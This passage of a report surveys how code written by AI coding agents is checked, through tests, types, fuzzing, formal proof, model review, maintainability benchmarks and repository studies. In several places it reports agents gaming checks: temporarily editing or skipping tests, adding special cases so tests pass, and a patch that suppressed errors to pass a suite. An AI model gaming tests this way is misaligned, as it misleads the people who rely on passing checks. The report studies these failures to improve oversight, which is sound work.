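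Alerts are the simplest protection against altered tests. A CI service can list every test that a change edits, deletes or skips, and hold the change until a person approves the list. The Bun project included a check for skipped tests in its 2026 rewrite. These alerts would miss the temporary edits in Ghosh's study, but those do little damage if CI runs the restored tests.

A complete ban on changing tests would be simpler to enforce, but tests sometimes have to change. For example, the test with an order of 60 has to change once the shop raises its free-delivery threshold to 70. An agent that may not edit that test must either stop or add a special case for orders of 60 to keep it passing. The special case would create a fault in the program in place of a correct edit that anyone could see. Even in the example of the 2 kg parcel, the right repair is to change a number in a test from 9 back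 to 5.

A workable compromise is to have the agent propose test changes separately from the code, with a reason for each, and have somebody who knows the shop's rules approve them. That person has to compare one number with the price list, which takes a minute and doesn't require reading the function. But a special case in the program would not appear among the test changes, so the code still has to be checked.

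## Stronger automated checks: properties, fuzzing, proof and review by another model

A person who approves only the changes to the tests won't notice a special case in the program. Other automated checks might catch it, because they examine the code itself, try inputs that nobody chose in advance, or prove something about every input. All of these checks still depend on a person, though in very different ways.

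### Types and static analysis

A type checker checks, before a program runs, that each part passes the kinds of value that other parts expect. In the web shop, weights and order values are both plain numbers. A programmer who swaps them and calls `delivery_fee(20, 2)` for a 2 kg parcel in an order worth 20 gets a fee of 9 instead of 5, and no error. If weights and money have separate types, the checker rejects the swapped call, even in code that no test runs. Basili and Selby's functional testers missed more than two thirds of such interface faults. Somebody has to choose the types, but an agent can write most of the declarations.

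Static analysis tools also examine code without running it, looking for patterns that are usually mistakes, such as using a variable before giving it a value. Neither kind of tool checks the code against the price list. The conditions `weight < 2` and `weight <= 2` use the same types and look equally normal, as does a special case. An agent can also silence a warning with a comment, so a CI service should list silenced warnings as well as skipped tests.

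### Rules, reference programs and crashes

In property-based testing, a person states a rule that must always hold, and a tool generates inputs and looks for one that breaks it. One rule for the delivery function is that a larger order never costs more to deliver:

```
for every weight, and any two orders a <= b:
    delivery_fee(weight, b) <= delivery_fee(weight, a)
```

Someone who knows the shop can check this rule without seeing the function. The rule also exposes the special case from the last section, where a 2 kg parcel costs 9 in an order worth exactly 20 but 5 in an order worth 19. If the tool draws whole weights from 1 to 30 and whole order values from 1 to 100, about one draw in 7,900 breaks the rule, so 100 draws would almost certainly miss the fault and 100,000 would almost certainly find it.

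However, the function that wrongly charges 9 for every 2 kg parcel satisfies the rule, and so does one that always returns 0. Rules strict enough to exclude every wrong fee would have to specify the fee for every parcel, as the price list does.

Models can propose such rules. *Intent Formalization* reports an experiment in which models wrote postconditions, which are rules that a function's result must satisfy. Tested on hundreds of real bugs in large Java projects, the postconditions caught one in eight, including some that Daikon had missed. The same paper argues that one well-chosen rule about a whole class can replace hundreds of rules about single functions. For the shop, such a rule might be that a basket's total is never negative. A person could realistically review a few such rules.

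Comparing a program with a reference program requires no rule for correct output, because the reference program supplies the expected output. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers, ran the results and compared what they printed. If one compiler's result differed from the rest, it was probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. The compilers' own test suites had missed these bugs. Adding the random programs to the GCC and LLVM test suites barely raised their coverage, so measuring coverage would not have shown that the suites were missing bugs.

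The human work went into the 40,000-line generator. Most of its complexity came from ensuring that every program it produced had only one correct result. The C standard leaves many situations open, where two correct compilers can disagree. A shop comparing two delivery functions would have the same difficulty with large orders to islands, where the price list doesn't settle the fee.

Knight and Leveson found many shared errors in separately written programs, but Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. Their explanation is that most compiler bugs occur in internal stages that differ greatly from one compiler to another. The same probably wouldn't be true of two delivery functions written by agents from the same request. A program that customers have used for years is a better reference, although a rewrite that matches it perfectly also reproduces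 its mistakes.

Fuzzing requires the least from a person, because a crash is wrong whatever the program is for. Over several years, GCC and LLVM developers fixed bugs, including many that Yang and colleagues had reported, and the rate at which random programs crashed their compilers fell at least a thousandfold. But looking for crashes would not reveal the shop's special case or its other wrong fees, because they never cause one.

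### Proof

Formal verification replaces sampled inputs with a proof. The specification has a precondition P, which describes the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition Q, which relates the result to the input. A tool called a verifier then checks a proof that for the program C,

for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(x, C(x)) holds

For the original delivery function, P could be that the weight is positive and the order value is not negative. Q could be that the fee is 0 for orders of at least 50, otherwise 5 for parcels up to 2 kg, and otherwise 9. No version with a boundary mistake or a special case could pass. But Q is about as long as the function and similar to it, so it takes as much effort to read. Proof saves more reading when a result is easier to describe than to compute. For example, a sorted list must contain the original items in sorted order, however complicated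 the sorting method is.

The best evidence that proof works comes from CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof for much of its translation. Yang and colleagues found six faults in its unproved front end that made it produce wrong code. Two more occurred because the formal description of one processor omitted a limit on the size of a number. They found no faults in the proved middle stages, where every other compiler they tested had some. After CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end, they tested the version then under development for about six years of computer time and found no wrong code.

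Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that keep data consistent across several servers. They found 16 bugs:

- Eleven were in the shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and the disk. One server assumed that a single read from the network returned a complete request, and it crashed when only part of the request had arrived.
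- Three were in the verification tools, two of which could approve incorrect programs.
- Two were in the specifications or the checks based on them.

The researchers found no bugs in the protocols that keep the servers consistent, although they searched for more than eight months. Mature systems without proofs have many bugs in such protocols. The interface code and specifications that contained bugs were typically only a few hundred lines long. Proof can therefore reduce the code that people must read carefully to a small part of the system, but it makes that part critical.

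One of the specification faults was in IronFleet, a Microsoft system. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the code that recognises repeated requests, and the program still passed verification. A shop built on the altered version might charge a customer twice when the network duplicated a message. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew the specification left this out, and that the application could deal with duplicates. Fonseca and colleagues admit that they did not notice the omission at first, so experts can evidently read a specification and miss what it leaves out.

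Their remedy, which resembles mutation testing, is a tool that disables parts of the program. If the proof still passes, the specification may be incomplete. They also built a fuzzer that duplicates network messages and simulates disk errors. Together with other tests, these tools detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

### Models that write proofs and specifications

Experts used to write the proofs by hand, which limited verification to a few critical systems. Models can now do much of this. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) had a model repeatedly repair its work using the verifier's error messages. This approach verified 725 of 782 programs in a benchmark for the language Dafny. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports lower results on CLEVER, a set of 161 problems in the proof language Lean. Given code that people had already checked, a specialised system completed 54 percent of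 the correctness proofs, and general frontier models completed at most 23.6 percent.

The verifier rejects a model's faulty proof, however plausible it looks. But Dafny lets programmers mark a statement as true without proof, so a CI service has to reject such exemptions. The specification is a greater difficulty. Most of these benchmarks supply a formal one, but a developer who gives an agent a two-sentence request does not. If the agent writes the specification, somebody has to check whether it matches the request.

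In *Beyond Type-checking* (2026), Nair, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write specifications in four setups. On one set of tasks, Lean accepted 85 to 96 percent of the attempts as well formed, but a well-formed specification can still describe the wrong behaviour. They also built a specification that passed every test of its postcondition, even though its precondition excluded every input the program had to handle. A proof using that specification would be valid but useless, like a proof that the delivery function is correct for parcels of negative weight. Because they built the specification deliberately, it doesn't show how often models make this mistake.

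Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested conditions closer to those a team faces. They used 1,403 short C programs that people wrote for programming contests, 903 of which were wrong. Three models each received the program and the problem description and wrote a specification, without being told whether the program was correct. A verifier then tried to prove that the program met the specification.

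| Model | Correct programs that passed, of 500 | Wrong programs that passed, of 903 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 126 (25.2%) | 33 (3.7%) |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 (15.6%) | 69 (7.6%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 (14.6%) | 83 (9.2%) |

Few wrong programs passed, but most correct ones failed, so a failure is weak evidence that a program is wrong. A pass is stronger evidence that it is correct, but far from conclusive. If half the programs checked were wrong, about 13 percent of those that passed with GPT-5.5's specifications would be wrong, and 39 percent with GPT-5.4-mini's. The models worked without extended reasoning, which may have lowered their results.

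When a specification let a wrong program pass, it had more often copied the program's behaviour than been too weak. Copying also occurred with one correct program, which used a formula to count the cells in a figure. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it wrote a specification requiring the result to equal that formula. The verifier accepted this at once, and would have done so even if the formula had been wrong. When the model was also given the problem description, its specification followed the description, but the verifier couldn't complete the proof. A team that rewards successful verification will therefore tend to get specifications that repeat the code.

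Researchers also find it difficult to judge specifications. In Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, the best model's specifications passed an automated check on 28 percent of 164 simple tasks. But specifications written by experts passed the part of the check that uses correct examples on only 30 percent of the tasks, because the models supplying the proofs often failed. The best model's low score may therefore reflect the difficulty of the proofs more than the quality of its specifications.

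### Rules that nobody has written down

Nobody has decided whether islanders with large orders should pay the shop's surcharge, so no proof can settle the question. Castle and Rubeck (2026), in *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches*, propose a way to collect such rules as cases arise. A team starts by writing the rules it knows in a short document called a "sketch". When a program's output looks wrong, a reviewer first checks the sketch. If the sketch already covers the case, the agent repairs the code. If it doesn't, a person with the authority to decide approves the correct output and the general rule behind it, and the agent must both add the rule to the sketch and change the code.

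Their demonstration program, which recommends cat breeds, chose a Persian for an owner with an allergy because Persians matched the owner's other wishes. A test that required a Siberian for this owner would correct only that recommendation. The approved rule, that preferences never override a hard requirement, also covers other owners.

In the experiment, eight of 14 prepared cases exposed a missing rule. GPT-5.4-mini then produced three versions of the program, all of which passed those eight cases. On 21 held-out cases, the version rebuilt from the raw examples passed 14, the one rebuilt from the sketch passed 17, and the one the agent repaired case by case passed 16. With one run of each, differences this small could be chance. In a separate run, the model received the complete rules at the start and passed all 21. Most of the difficulty was therefore in finding the rules, which people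 have to do by looking at outputs and deciding which are wrong.

### Review by a second model

A second model can review the code in place of a person. It needs no formal specification and can flag a misleading name as well as a wrong fee. It may even judge correctness better than a proof does when a model wrote the specification. Wang and colleagues found that having a model reason about the code in ordinary language predicted whether a program met its requirements better than their formal specifications did.

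To judge a reviewer, a team needs to know what share of wrong changes it catches and what share of good ones it flags by mistake. Suppose one change in ten is wrong, and a reviewer flags 60 percent of the wrong changes and 10 percent of the good ones. Among 1,000 changes, it catches 60 of the 100 wrong ones and lets 40 through, but it also flags 90 good ones, so more than half of its flags are false alarms.

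Many benchmarks measure neither rate well, because they score a reviewer on how closely its wording resembles human reviewers' comments. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) criticises this practice and instead uses 584 pull requests that each introduced a known defect. It measures how often a reviewer identifies the defect and what share of its comments are useful. The model judges in the studies by Ghosh and by Zhong and colleagues had the narrower job of recognising that an agent had cheated on its tests. They did well on small puzzles and much worse on larger projects.

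A reviewer can also find a defect and still approve the change. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), models from the Claude 5.5 family reviewed plausible patches, many of them wrong. Haiku, the smallest model, accepted 28 wrong patches at its high effort setting, but 16 of those reviews identified the defect. It may have approved these patches because it classed the faulty behaviour as outside the task's requirements. A CI service that records only the verdict would discard these warnings, so somebody should read the comments on approved changes too.

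The models supported 216 of their 232 rejections with evidence that a person could check, either an input with its output or a command they had run and its result. Most false alarms were about behaviour that the project's official fix also had. A person settles such an alarm by deciding whether the behaviour is acceptable, which seldom requires reading the patch.

More context can make a model worse at reviewing code. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) compared models' reviews with human comments on 350 pull requests and found that adding the unstructured contents of files made models worse at detecting problems that depend on the surrounding code. The programmers Bacchelli and Bird surveyed said that human reviewers who know the files are particularly good at finding such problems.

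A reviewer that is the same model as the author may also make the same mistakes. Castle and Rubeck warn that a reviewer can share the implementation's blind spots, but they did not measure this. The closest evidence is indirect. Programs by agents from five vendors often failed on the same inputs, and two copies of one model presumably have more in common than agents from different vendors. Reviewing is a different task from writing, so a second copy may still catch slips. It is least likely to help when the request is ambiguous and both copies read it the same way. A reviewer from another vendor is probably safer, though its mistakes are not independent of the author's.

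### What people still have to read

| Method | What a person reads or decides |
|---|---|
| Types and static analysis | The choice of types, and any silenced warnings |
| Property-based tests | A few general rules, and whether they have exceptions |
| Reference comparison | Each difference in output, and which program is right |
| Fuzzing | Reports of crashes |
| Formal proof | The whole specification, its assumptions, and the code outside the proof |
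| Review by a model | The objections, including those in reviews that approve |

Proof goes furthest in finding faults without a human reader, but it needs the most precise statement of what the program should do. Types and fuzzing need almost no such statement, so they can't confirm that the shop charges the right fees. A team might use types and fuzzing everywhere and reserve proof for parts such as payments, where a short specification covers a lot of complicated code.

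Apart from review by a model, these methods do little to keep code easy to change, and a program can be proved correct and still be tangled. Castle and Rubeck propose maintaining the sketch and treating the code as disposable. In an earlier run of their experiment, the program grew to 298 lines with 110 decision points as the agent repaired it case by case. When the agent discarded the code and rewrote it from the sketch, the program had 228 lines and 70 decision points, and it passed one more held-out case.

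## Studies of later change: can unread code still be modified

Code is only disposable if an agent or a person can change or replace it when there is a new requirement. Suppose the shop's delivery function passes every test, and the shop then starts selling abroad, with fees that depend on the country. How hard the function is to change will depend on how the code is organised and who understands it, and the test suite doesn't measure either. Most benchmarks for coding agents also don't measure how hard an agent's code is to change later, because each task starts from code that people wrote. Several studies from 2026 do, by having agents build on their own earlier work.

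### Agents that extend their own programs

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 36 problems, divided into 196 stages in all. In one problem, the agent writes a program that searches source code. The first version has to find exact text and simple patterns in Python files. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic corrections, then three more languages. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python will have to rewrite much of it at the second stage. At each stage the agent receives its own earlier code and a new description, but no record of the previous conversation, and it never sees the tests.

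No agent passed every test at every stage of any problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8 percent of the stages. This is a strict measure because tests from earlier stages still apply, so one early mistake can fail every later stage. Counting only the tests for new requirements, GPT 5.5 passed 28.1 percent of the stages. Across agents, the pass rate for the main features fell from 64.6 percent at the first stage to 35.5 percent at the last, while the average cost of a stage more than doubled.

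The researchers also measured the code itself. Their measure of erosion starts from cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly the number of decisions in a function plus one. The delivery function has two "if" statements, so its complexity is 3. Each function then gets a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of the functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

The delivery function has six lines and a mass of about 7. If the shop's only other function were a 100-line checkout routine with a complexity of 20, that routine would have a mass of 200, and erosion would be about 96 percent. A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

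Erosion rose during 77 percent of the agents' attempts, and verbosity rose during 75.5 percent. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. By the end, it handled each of seven options in two nearly identical branches, with no shared helper. Average erosion was 0.68 for the agents' programs and 0.34 for 473 open-source Python projects. This comparison is rough because the agents' programs were small and new, while the open-source projects had been maintained over time.

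Data in the paper's appendix count against the explanation that the agents failed later stages because their code had eroded. Erosion had practically no correlation with the pass rate at the next stage (−0.02) and only a weak one with that stage's cost (0.17). Program length predicted both better (−0.21 and 0.50). Later stages may also simply be harder, and the experiment had no comparison group that attempted them starting from clean code.

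A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid made the code look better. GPT 5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. But the share of stages at which it passed all the tests also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 percent, a difference of 11 stages. Two other models had a smaller drop in passing stages or none. Code that started cleaner mostly still got worse from one stage to the next, although GPT 5.4's code improved over time with this prompt. A team that gave its agents such instructions and tracked a quality score would see the score improve without learning whether the next change had become easier.

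### Successive changes to real projects

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) grouped past changes to seven open-source projects in five programming languages into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of work such as moving to a new version of a database library. Agents worked through a project's milestones in order, building on their own earlier code. For comparison, agents also attempted each milestone separately, starting from the developers' code at that point.

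The score combines recall, the share of the new tests that the agent makes pass, with precision, which falls when old tests break:

precision = (tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Agents scored over 80 percent when they attempted milestones separately, but the best score for attempting them in sequence was 38 percent, by Claude Opus 4.6. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93 to 21 percent. No agent fully completed more than about 13 percent of the milestones in sequence.

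The gap is real but probably smaller than it looks. The average milestone has 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones. An agent that passes all 17 new tests but breaks 17 old ones, under 0.3 percent of them, has a precision of 51 percent and a score of 68. A test that stays broken also appears to count against later milestones until someone fixes it. Scores on separate milestones are high partly because the researchers revised the task descriptions until strong agents could usually solve the tasks one at a time.

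The breakdown of the scores, which is more useful than the totals, shows that the agents kept building new features at a nearly steady rate. Precision stopped improving, as regressions piled up faster than the agents repaired them. In an ordinary project, a CI service would have blocked many of these changes because the old tests would have failed. The result is therefore a good argument for running the whole test suite on every change, but weaker evidence about code that has passed it.

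Deng and colleagues found patches that passed the tests but made the code worse. In nushell, a command-line program with its own language, the task was to report an error when somebody uses "break" or "continue" outside a loop. The developers added a check for this and exempted one known false alarm. The agent deleted the function that recognises loops, removed the checks that used it and suppressed the error in every block of code. The tests passed because another function happened to catch the mistake.

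The shop would have a similar fault if an agent removed free shipping from the delivery function and customers with large orders still paid nothing because the checkout page happened to set their fee to 0. Tests of the page would pass, but the mistake would surface when someone tidied the page or when the phone app called the function directly. METR's maintainers rejected some patches that passed the tests because the code was poor, and a reader who knew nushell would probably have objected to the nushell patch. But Deng and colleagues present it only as an example, so it doesn't show how often a passing suite hides such damage.

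*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around the CI loop. Each of its 100 tasks starts from an old version of a Python project and ends at a newer one, on average 233 days later. In each round, one agent checks which of the newer version's tests fail and writes up to five requirements. A second agent then changes the code, and the tests run again, for up to 20 rounds. Most of the 20 models completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a test that had passed before. Only two Claude Opus models did so in more than half. Newer models always did better than older ones from the same company, so these figures will soon be out of date.

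The same paper compares the models' successful solutions with the developers' own code. Fifteen of the 20 models scored better than the developers on a tool that checks naming, line length and similar conventions, but all 20 scored worse on an index that reflects how complicated the code is. A team that relies on a style checker instead of a reader would miss this added complexity.

### Whose code the agent inherits

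Testing whether agents' code is itself harder to change requires giving the same agent the same task twice, once on top of developers' earlier changes and once on top of an agent's. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) did this with five coding systems and two models, in sequences of three changes. Over 1,996 later tasks, the agents' resolution rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on an agent's changes.

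Nearly all of that disadvantage came from tests that the earlier changes had already broken. When the earlier agent's code passed all the earlier tests, later agents had no measurable disadvantage. In an exploratory analysis, they seemed to benefit, and used less text, when the earlier agent had worked on the same functions.

This is the best evidence so far that a passing suite can keep code modifiable without a human reader, at least when the next author is also an agent. It fits the near-zero correlation in SlopCodeBench, where untidy code weakly predicted higher costs and barely predicted failure. However, the evidence covers only three changes, and damage like that in nushell may not cause problems until the tenth. The tests also came from the benchmark, and an agent's own suite would presumably let more faults through to the next task. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*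 (2026) reports that agent code can affect later maintenance, and calls for safeguards that check more than whether the immediate task succeeded.

### People who change code they did not write

The best experiment with people predates coding agents. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) recruited 151 participants, 95 percent of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application with or without an AI assistant. In the second, new participants each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. Those who inherited AI-assisted code took about as long as the others and produced code of similar quality. Any advantage from the AI assistance was small at most and very uncertain.

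That is reassuring about the code, but it is little evidence about unread code. The study ran in late 2024, when assistants completed lines and answered questions, and the developers who used them presumably saw most of what they accepted. More importantly, everyone in the second phase was new to the code, like Naur's group B, whether or not AI had helped to write it. The experiment therefore couldn't have detected what a team loses when its members no longer know their own program.

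Researchers have begun to call this loss comprehension debt or cognitive debt, but they have discussed it much more than measured it. According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), most experiments test how well people understand libraries or existing projects after working with an AI assistant, not how well they understand code they have just produced with one.

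Much of the remaining evidence is self-reported. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) analysed diaries from student projects, 621 of them by 207 students according to *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026). Some students routinely pasted a whole screen layout into ChatGPT, described the arrangement they wanted and used whatever came back, but could not change the layout themselves when they later had to. In other cases, students used AI to help them understand the code. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* argues that people can use AI heavily and still understand the code, as long as they check it and can explain it. Professionals in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) similarly say that they add new features easily but find a function from six months ago strangely hard to debug, a difficulty programmers also have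 with old code they wrote themselves. These accounts make the problem believable but do not show how large it is.

### Understanding on demand

All of this assumes that a person will have to change the code, which some developers dispute. *What is the quality of software that AI writes?* sums up their view in the phrase "source code is the new assembly code", meaning a layer that people can leave to the machine. In their view, when the shop needs fees for other countries, an agent can read the delivery code in seconds, explain it to anyone who asks and make the change, or rewrite the code if it is too tangled. The colleague who reviewed the code a year earlier has either left or forgotten most of it.

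Some teams already work like this. One participant in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) has AI analyse and fix each bug, then runs the regression tests. The study comments that this bypasses the debt instead of repaying it and makes the team more dependent on AI. That dependence is not necessarily a mistake, since teams also depend on compilers, but it becomes one if the agent cannot provide an understanding of the code when the team needs it.

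There is fairly good evidence, from SWE-Milestone as well as the comparison of inherited code, that agents can supply the understanding needed for ordinary changes. In SWE-Milestone, the models that read and searched more scored higher than others run in the same company's tool, and the two best Claude models each made over 7,000 reading and searching calls. Reading code therefore still seems to matter, though a person need not do it. Stronger models may simply read more, however, so the reading may not be the cause of the higher scores. The agents also worked faster once they knew a project. At the start of a sequence they needed slightly more steps than on the same milestones attempted separately, but from about a tenth of the way to halfway through they needed fewer, at most about 17 percent fewer. This resembles the advantage that Naur's group A had, but it is smaller and it fades. After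 the tool condensed a long session to save space, Opus 4.6 went back to reading the project.

Having an agent rewrite a program can be cheap. With GPT 5.5, a stage of SlopCodeBench took about six minutes and cost about $1.50, so rewriting one of those programs from scratch would cost a few dollars. Castle and Rubeck's agent got a shorter and slightly better program by rewriting it from the sketch. But most of the effort in replacing a program goes into making sure that the new one still does everything people rely on, including things that no description mentions. If nobody understands the old code, developers can learn what is missing only from tests and users, so a rewrite needs a better test suite than a small change does.

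Agents also can't read reasons that nobody recorded. Suppose the delivery function charges the island surcharge for one mainland postcode. The code would be the same whether the courier refuses to cross a narrow bridge there or somebody mistyped a number. An agent that tidies the list could remove the exception, and an agent asked to explain it could give a plausible but wrong reason. A human newcomer would have the same problem, but the person who added the exception could explain it. If an agent added it in a session that nobody followed, there may be nobody who knows the reason.

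SWE-Milestone provides some indirect evidence on this. It compared an automatic grouping of the changes in one scikit-learn release with a human annotator's grouping, which was based on the release notes and resolved issues. The two agreed well where the work had clear technical boundaries, as in documentation, and disagreed where changes shared only a purpose. The annotator put 37 fixes together because they all made the library more stable, while the automatic method split them across eight groups according to the code they touched. The method relied mainly on dependencies in the code, so a model asked directly about purpose might do better. Even so, the annotator's advantage came from written records, which an agent could also read. Adding a sentence of explanation to each change would take a team little effort and would answer the question about the postcode.

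An outage is a harder case, and none of these experiments covers one. The benchmarks begin with a written requirement or a failing test, whereas an outage might begin with customers who can't pay and several programs that might be the cause. An agent can probably search the logs and code faster than a tired engineer. But somebody has to decide within minutes whether to apply its repair to the live system, and the usual protection, a test that reproduces the fault, may not exist yet. A person who knows the system can tell whether the agent's explanation makes sense, but someone who first opens the code during the outage can only trust the agent or undo the latest release, and undoing the release won't help if the fault is older.

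## Repository data and surveys: how agents' code is checked in practice

How a team handles each pull request partly determines whether anyone knows the code before an outage. Open-source projects publicly record which tests came with a change, who commented on it and who merged it. Many researchers have used AIDev, a collection of more than 932,000 pull requests from GitHub. Much of it dates from before November 2025, so it mostly covers agents older than those of late 2026.

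### Whether tests run the lines that agents change

A CI service can report a pass even if no test has run the new code. To find out how often agents' changes go untested, Dipongkor and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, took 4,882 pull requests by five agents, 532 in Java and 4,350 in Python. Only about half of those that changed program code also changed tests. The researchers then measured coverage of the lines the agents had added:

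1. They kept merged pull requests from projects with at least ten by agents, provided that they could build the project. That left 213 in Java and 1,664 in Python.
2. They ran each project's whole test suite and recorded which of the added lines it executed.
3. If the agent had also changed tests, they undid those test changes and ran the suite again. The difference between the two runs was the contribution of the agent's tests.

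| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Added lines that existing tests executed | 61.5% | 27.0% |
| Average coverage where the agent changed tests, without its test changes | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| The same, with its test changes | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| Pull requests with test changes in which these raised coverage | 35.9% | 22.5% |

In 65 percent of the Python pull requests, existing tests executed none of the added lines, though some of those suites may not have run properly in the researchers' setup. A pass from a suite that never runs the new code is very little evidence about the change. Error-handling code had the least coverage. In both languages, tests missed more than 80 percent of the lines in blocks that catch errors. In the web shop, this might be the code that decides what happens when a customer's card is declined after the order has gone through.

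The number of tests the agents wrote overstates how much those tests contributed. Among the Python pull requests that changed tests without raising coverage, about three quarters added new tests. However, coverage does not rise when a new test checks the result of a line that existing tests already ran. Many of the Java pull requests also had no coverage to gain, because existing tests already ran every added line.

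*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with people, which Dipongkor and colleagues did not do. It covers 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java projects. Overall, 60.1 percent of the pull requests involving agents changed tests, compared with 59.4 percent of the others. But the agents worked more in projects that test less. For changes of the same size in a typical project, the figures were 55.0 percent with agents and 45.8 percent without. In the 95 projects where the researchers could measure coverage, they found no difference in how well the tests covered changes to the program. This comparison included only pull requests that also changed tests.

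Maintainers don't seem to insist on tests. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, found that agents' pull requests had largely similar merge rates whether or not they included tests.

### Stand-ins and weakened tests

A test of the shop's checkout might replace the courier's price service with a mock, a stand-in that always returns 5. This makes the test fast and repeatable, but the test will keep passing even if the courier changes the format of its replies and the real checkout stops working.

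*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) looked for mocks in 1.2 million commits (saved changes) made in 2025 across 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Among commits that changed tests, 36 percent of agents' commits added mocks, compared with 26 percent of the others. The researchers found mocks by searching for names containing words such as "mock" and "fake", a method that was correct in 94 of the 100 commits they checked by hand. They did not judge whether the tests could practically have used the real components, so the study does not show that agents use too many mocks. A mock is usually better when, for example, the real component would charge a credit card.

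Merged code shows little sign that agents routinely remove inconvenient tests. Milanese and colleagues found that pull requests involving agents deleted and modified tests less often than others of the same size in the same project. When they modified a test, they more often added assertions. But a change that weakened a test may have been less likely to get merged, and an agent can add one assertion while loosening another.

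Leaving old tests alone can also be a mistake. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents repaired failing tests but did worst on passing tests that no longer checked the updated behaviour. Such tests don't fail, so nothing prompts an agent to look at them, and somebody has to notice that they have become irrelevant.

### Fixes that projects did not merge

In *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) followed 8,106 pull requests in which agents tried to fix something. Projects merged 65.0 percent, closed 26.1 percent without merging and left 8.9 percent open. The merge rate ranged from 42 percent for GitHub Copilot to 82 percent for OpenAI Codex, though the agents may have worked on different kinds of task.

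Two of the researchers then read a random sample of 326 closed pull requests and recorded the main reason each was closed. The most common reason, at 22.1 percent, was that another pull request had already solved the problem. Failing tests accounted for 18.1 percent, incorrect or incomplete fixes for 15.3 percent, and failed builds and deployments for about 5 percent. Many of the rest had stalled or no longer mattered.

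Among the closures with technical reasons, about two fifths happened because reviewers objected to the fix itself. A project that merged whatever passed its tests would presumably have accepted some of those fixes, though others may have failed tests too. The study did not check whether the merged fixes were correct, so it can't show how many wrong ones got past both the tests and the reviewers.

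### Tests that fail at random

A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others although the program hasn't changed, perhaps because the test depends on network speed. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes a repair agent at Meta that had trouble with flaky tests. The agent starts from a failing test and writes a patch. Engineers see the patch only if the test now passes, a second model approves and the CI checks succeed.

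Over three months in 2025, the agent published 1,589 patches. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of them, all of which had passed the automated checks, and merged 405, less than a third. Many of the unmerged patches weren't necessarily bad. In a sample of 100 comments from engineers, 47 were about tests that somebody had already fixed or that were flaky. Maddila and colleagues do not count the flaky ones separately.

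Suppose a test of the shop's checkout fails at random in one run out of ten. If an agent responds to such a failure with a useless change, the test has a 90 percent chance of passing afterwards, and the change looks like a repair. Meta addressed this problem by rerunning failing tests before the agent started, to confirm that they failed reliably. One extra run would filter out 90 percent of the checkout test's random failures, but only half of those from a test that fails half the time. Meta also gave the agent a more consistent environment to work in.

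Random failures also lead people to ignore real ones. If a suite has 1,000 tests, and each fails at random once in 10,000 runs, about one in ten runs of the suite will fail even when nothing is wrong, so developers get used to rerunning it. If a real fault makes a test fail half the time, and the team allows up to three runs, the faulty change has an 88 percent chance of passing at least once. A CI service should therefore record that a test failed before it passed, and a team that no longer reads its code has more reason to check that record.

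### Who reviews agents' pull requests

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular projects. Sixty-one percent had no recorded review, and another 23 percent had reviews only from other agents. People visibly took part in only 16 percent.

Within the same projects, however, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1 percent of agents' pull requests and 30.8 percent of people's, which suggests that they do not take agents' code on trust. The projects that receive most of the agents' code may review less of everything. Duma and colleagues also counted silent approvals as no review, since they could not tell whether anyone had read the code.

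The reviews differed more in content. About a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests told an agent to do something, such as fix a failing check, compared with under 2 percent on people's pull requests. Counting human comments therefore overstates how much people have judged agents' code.

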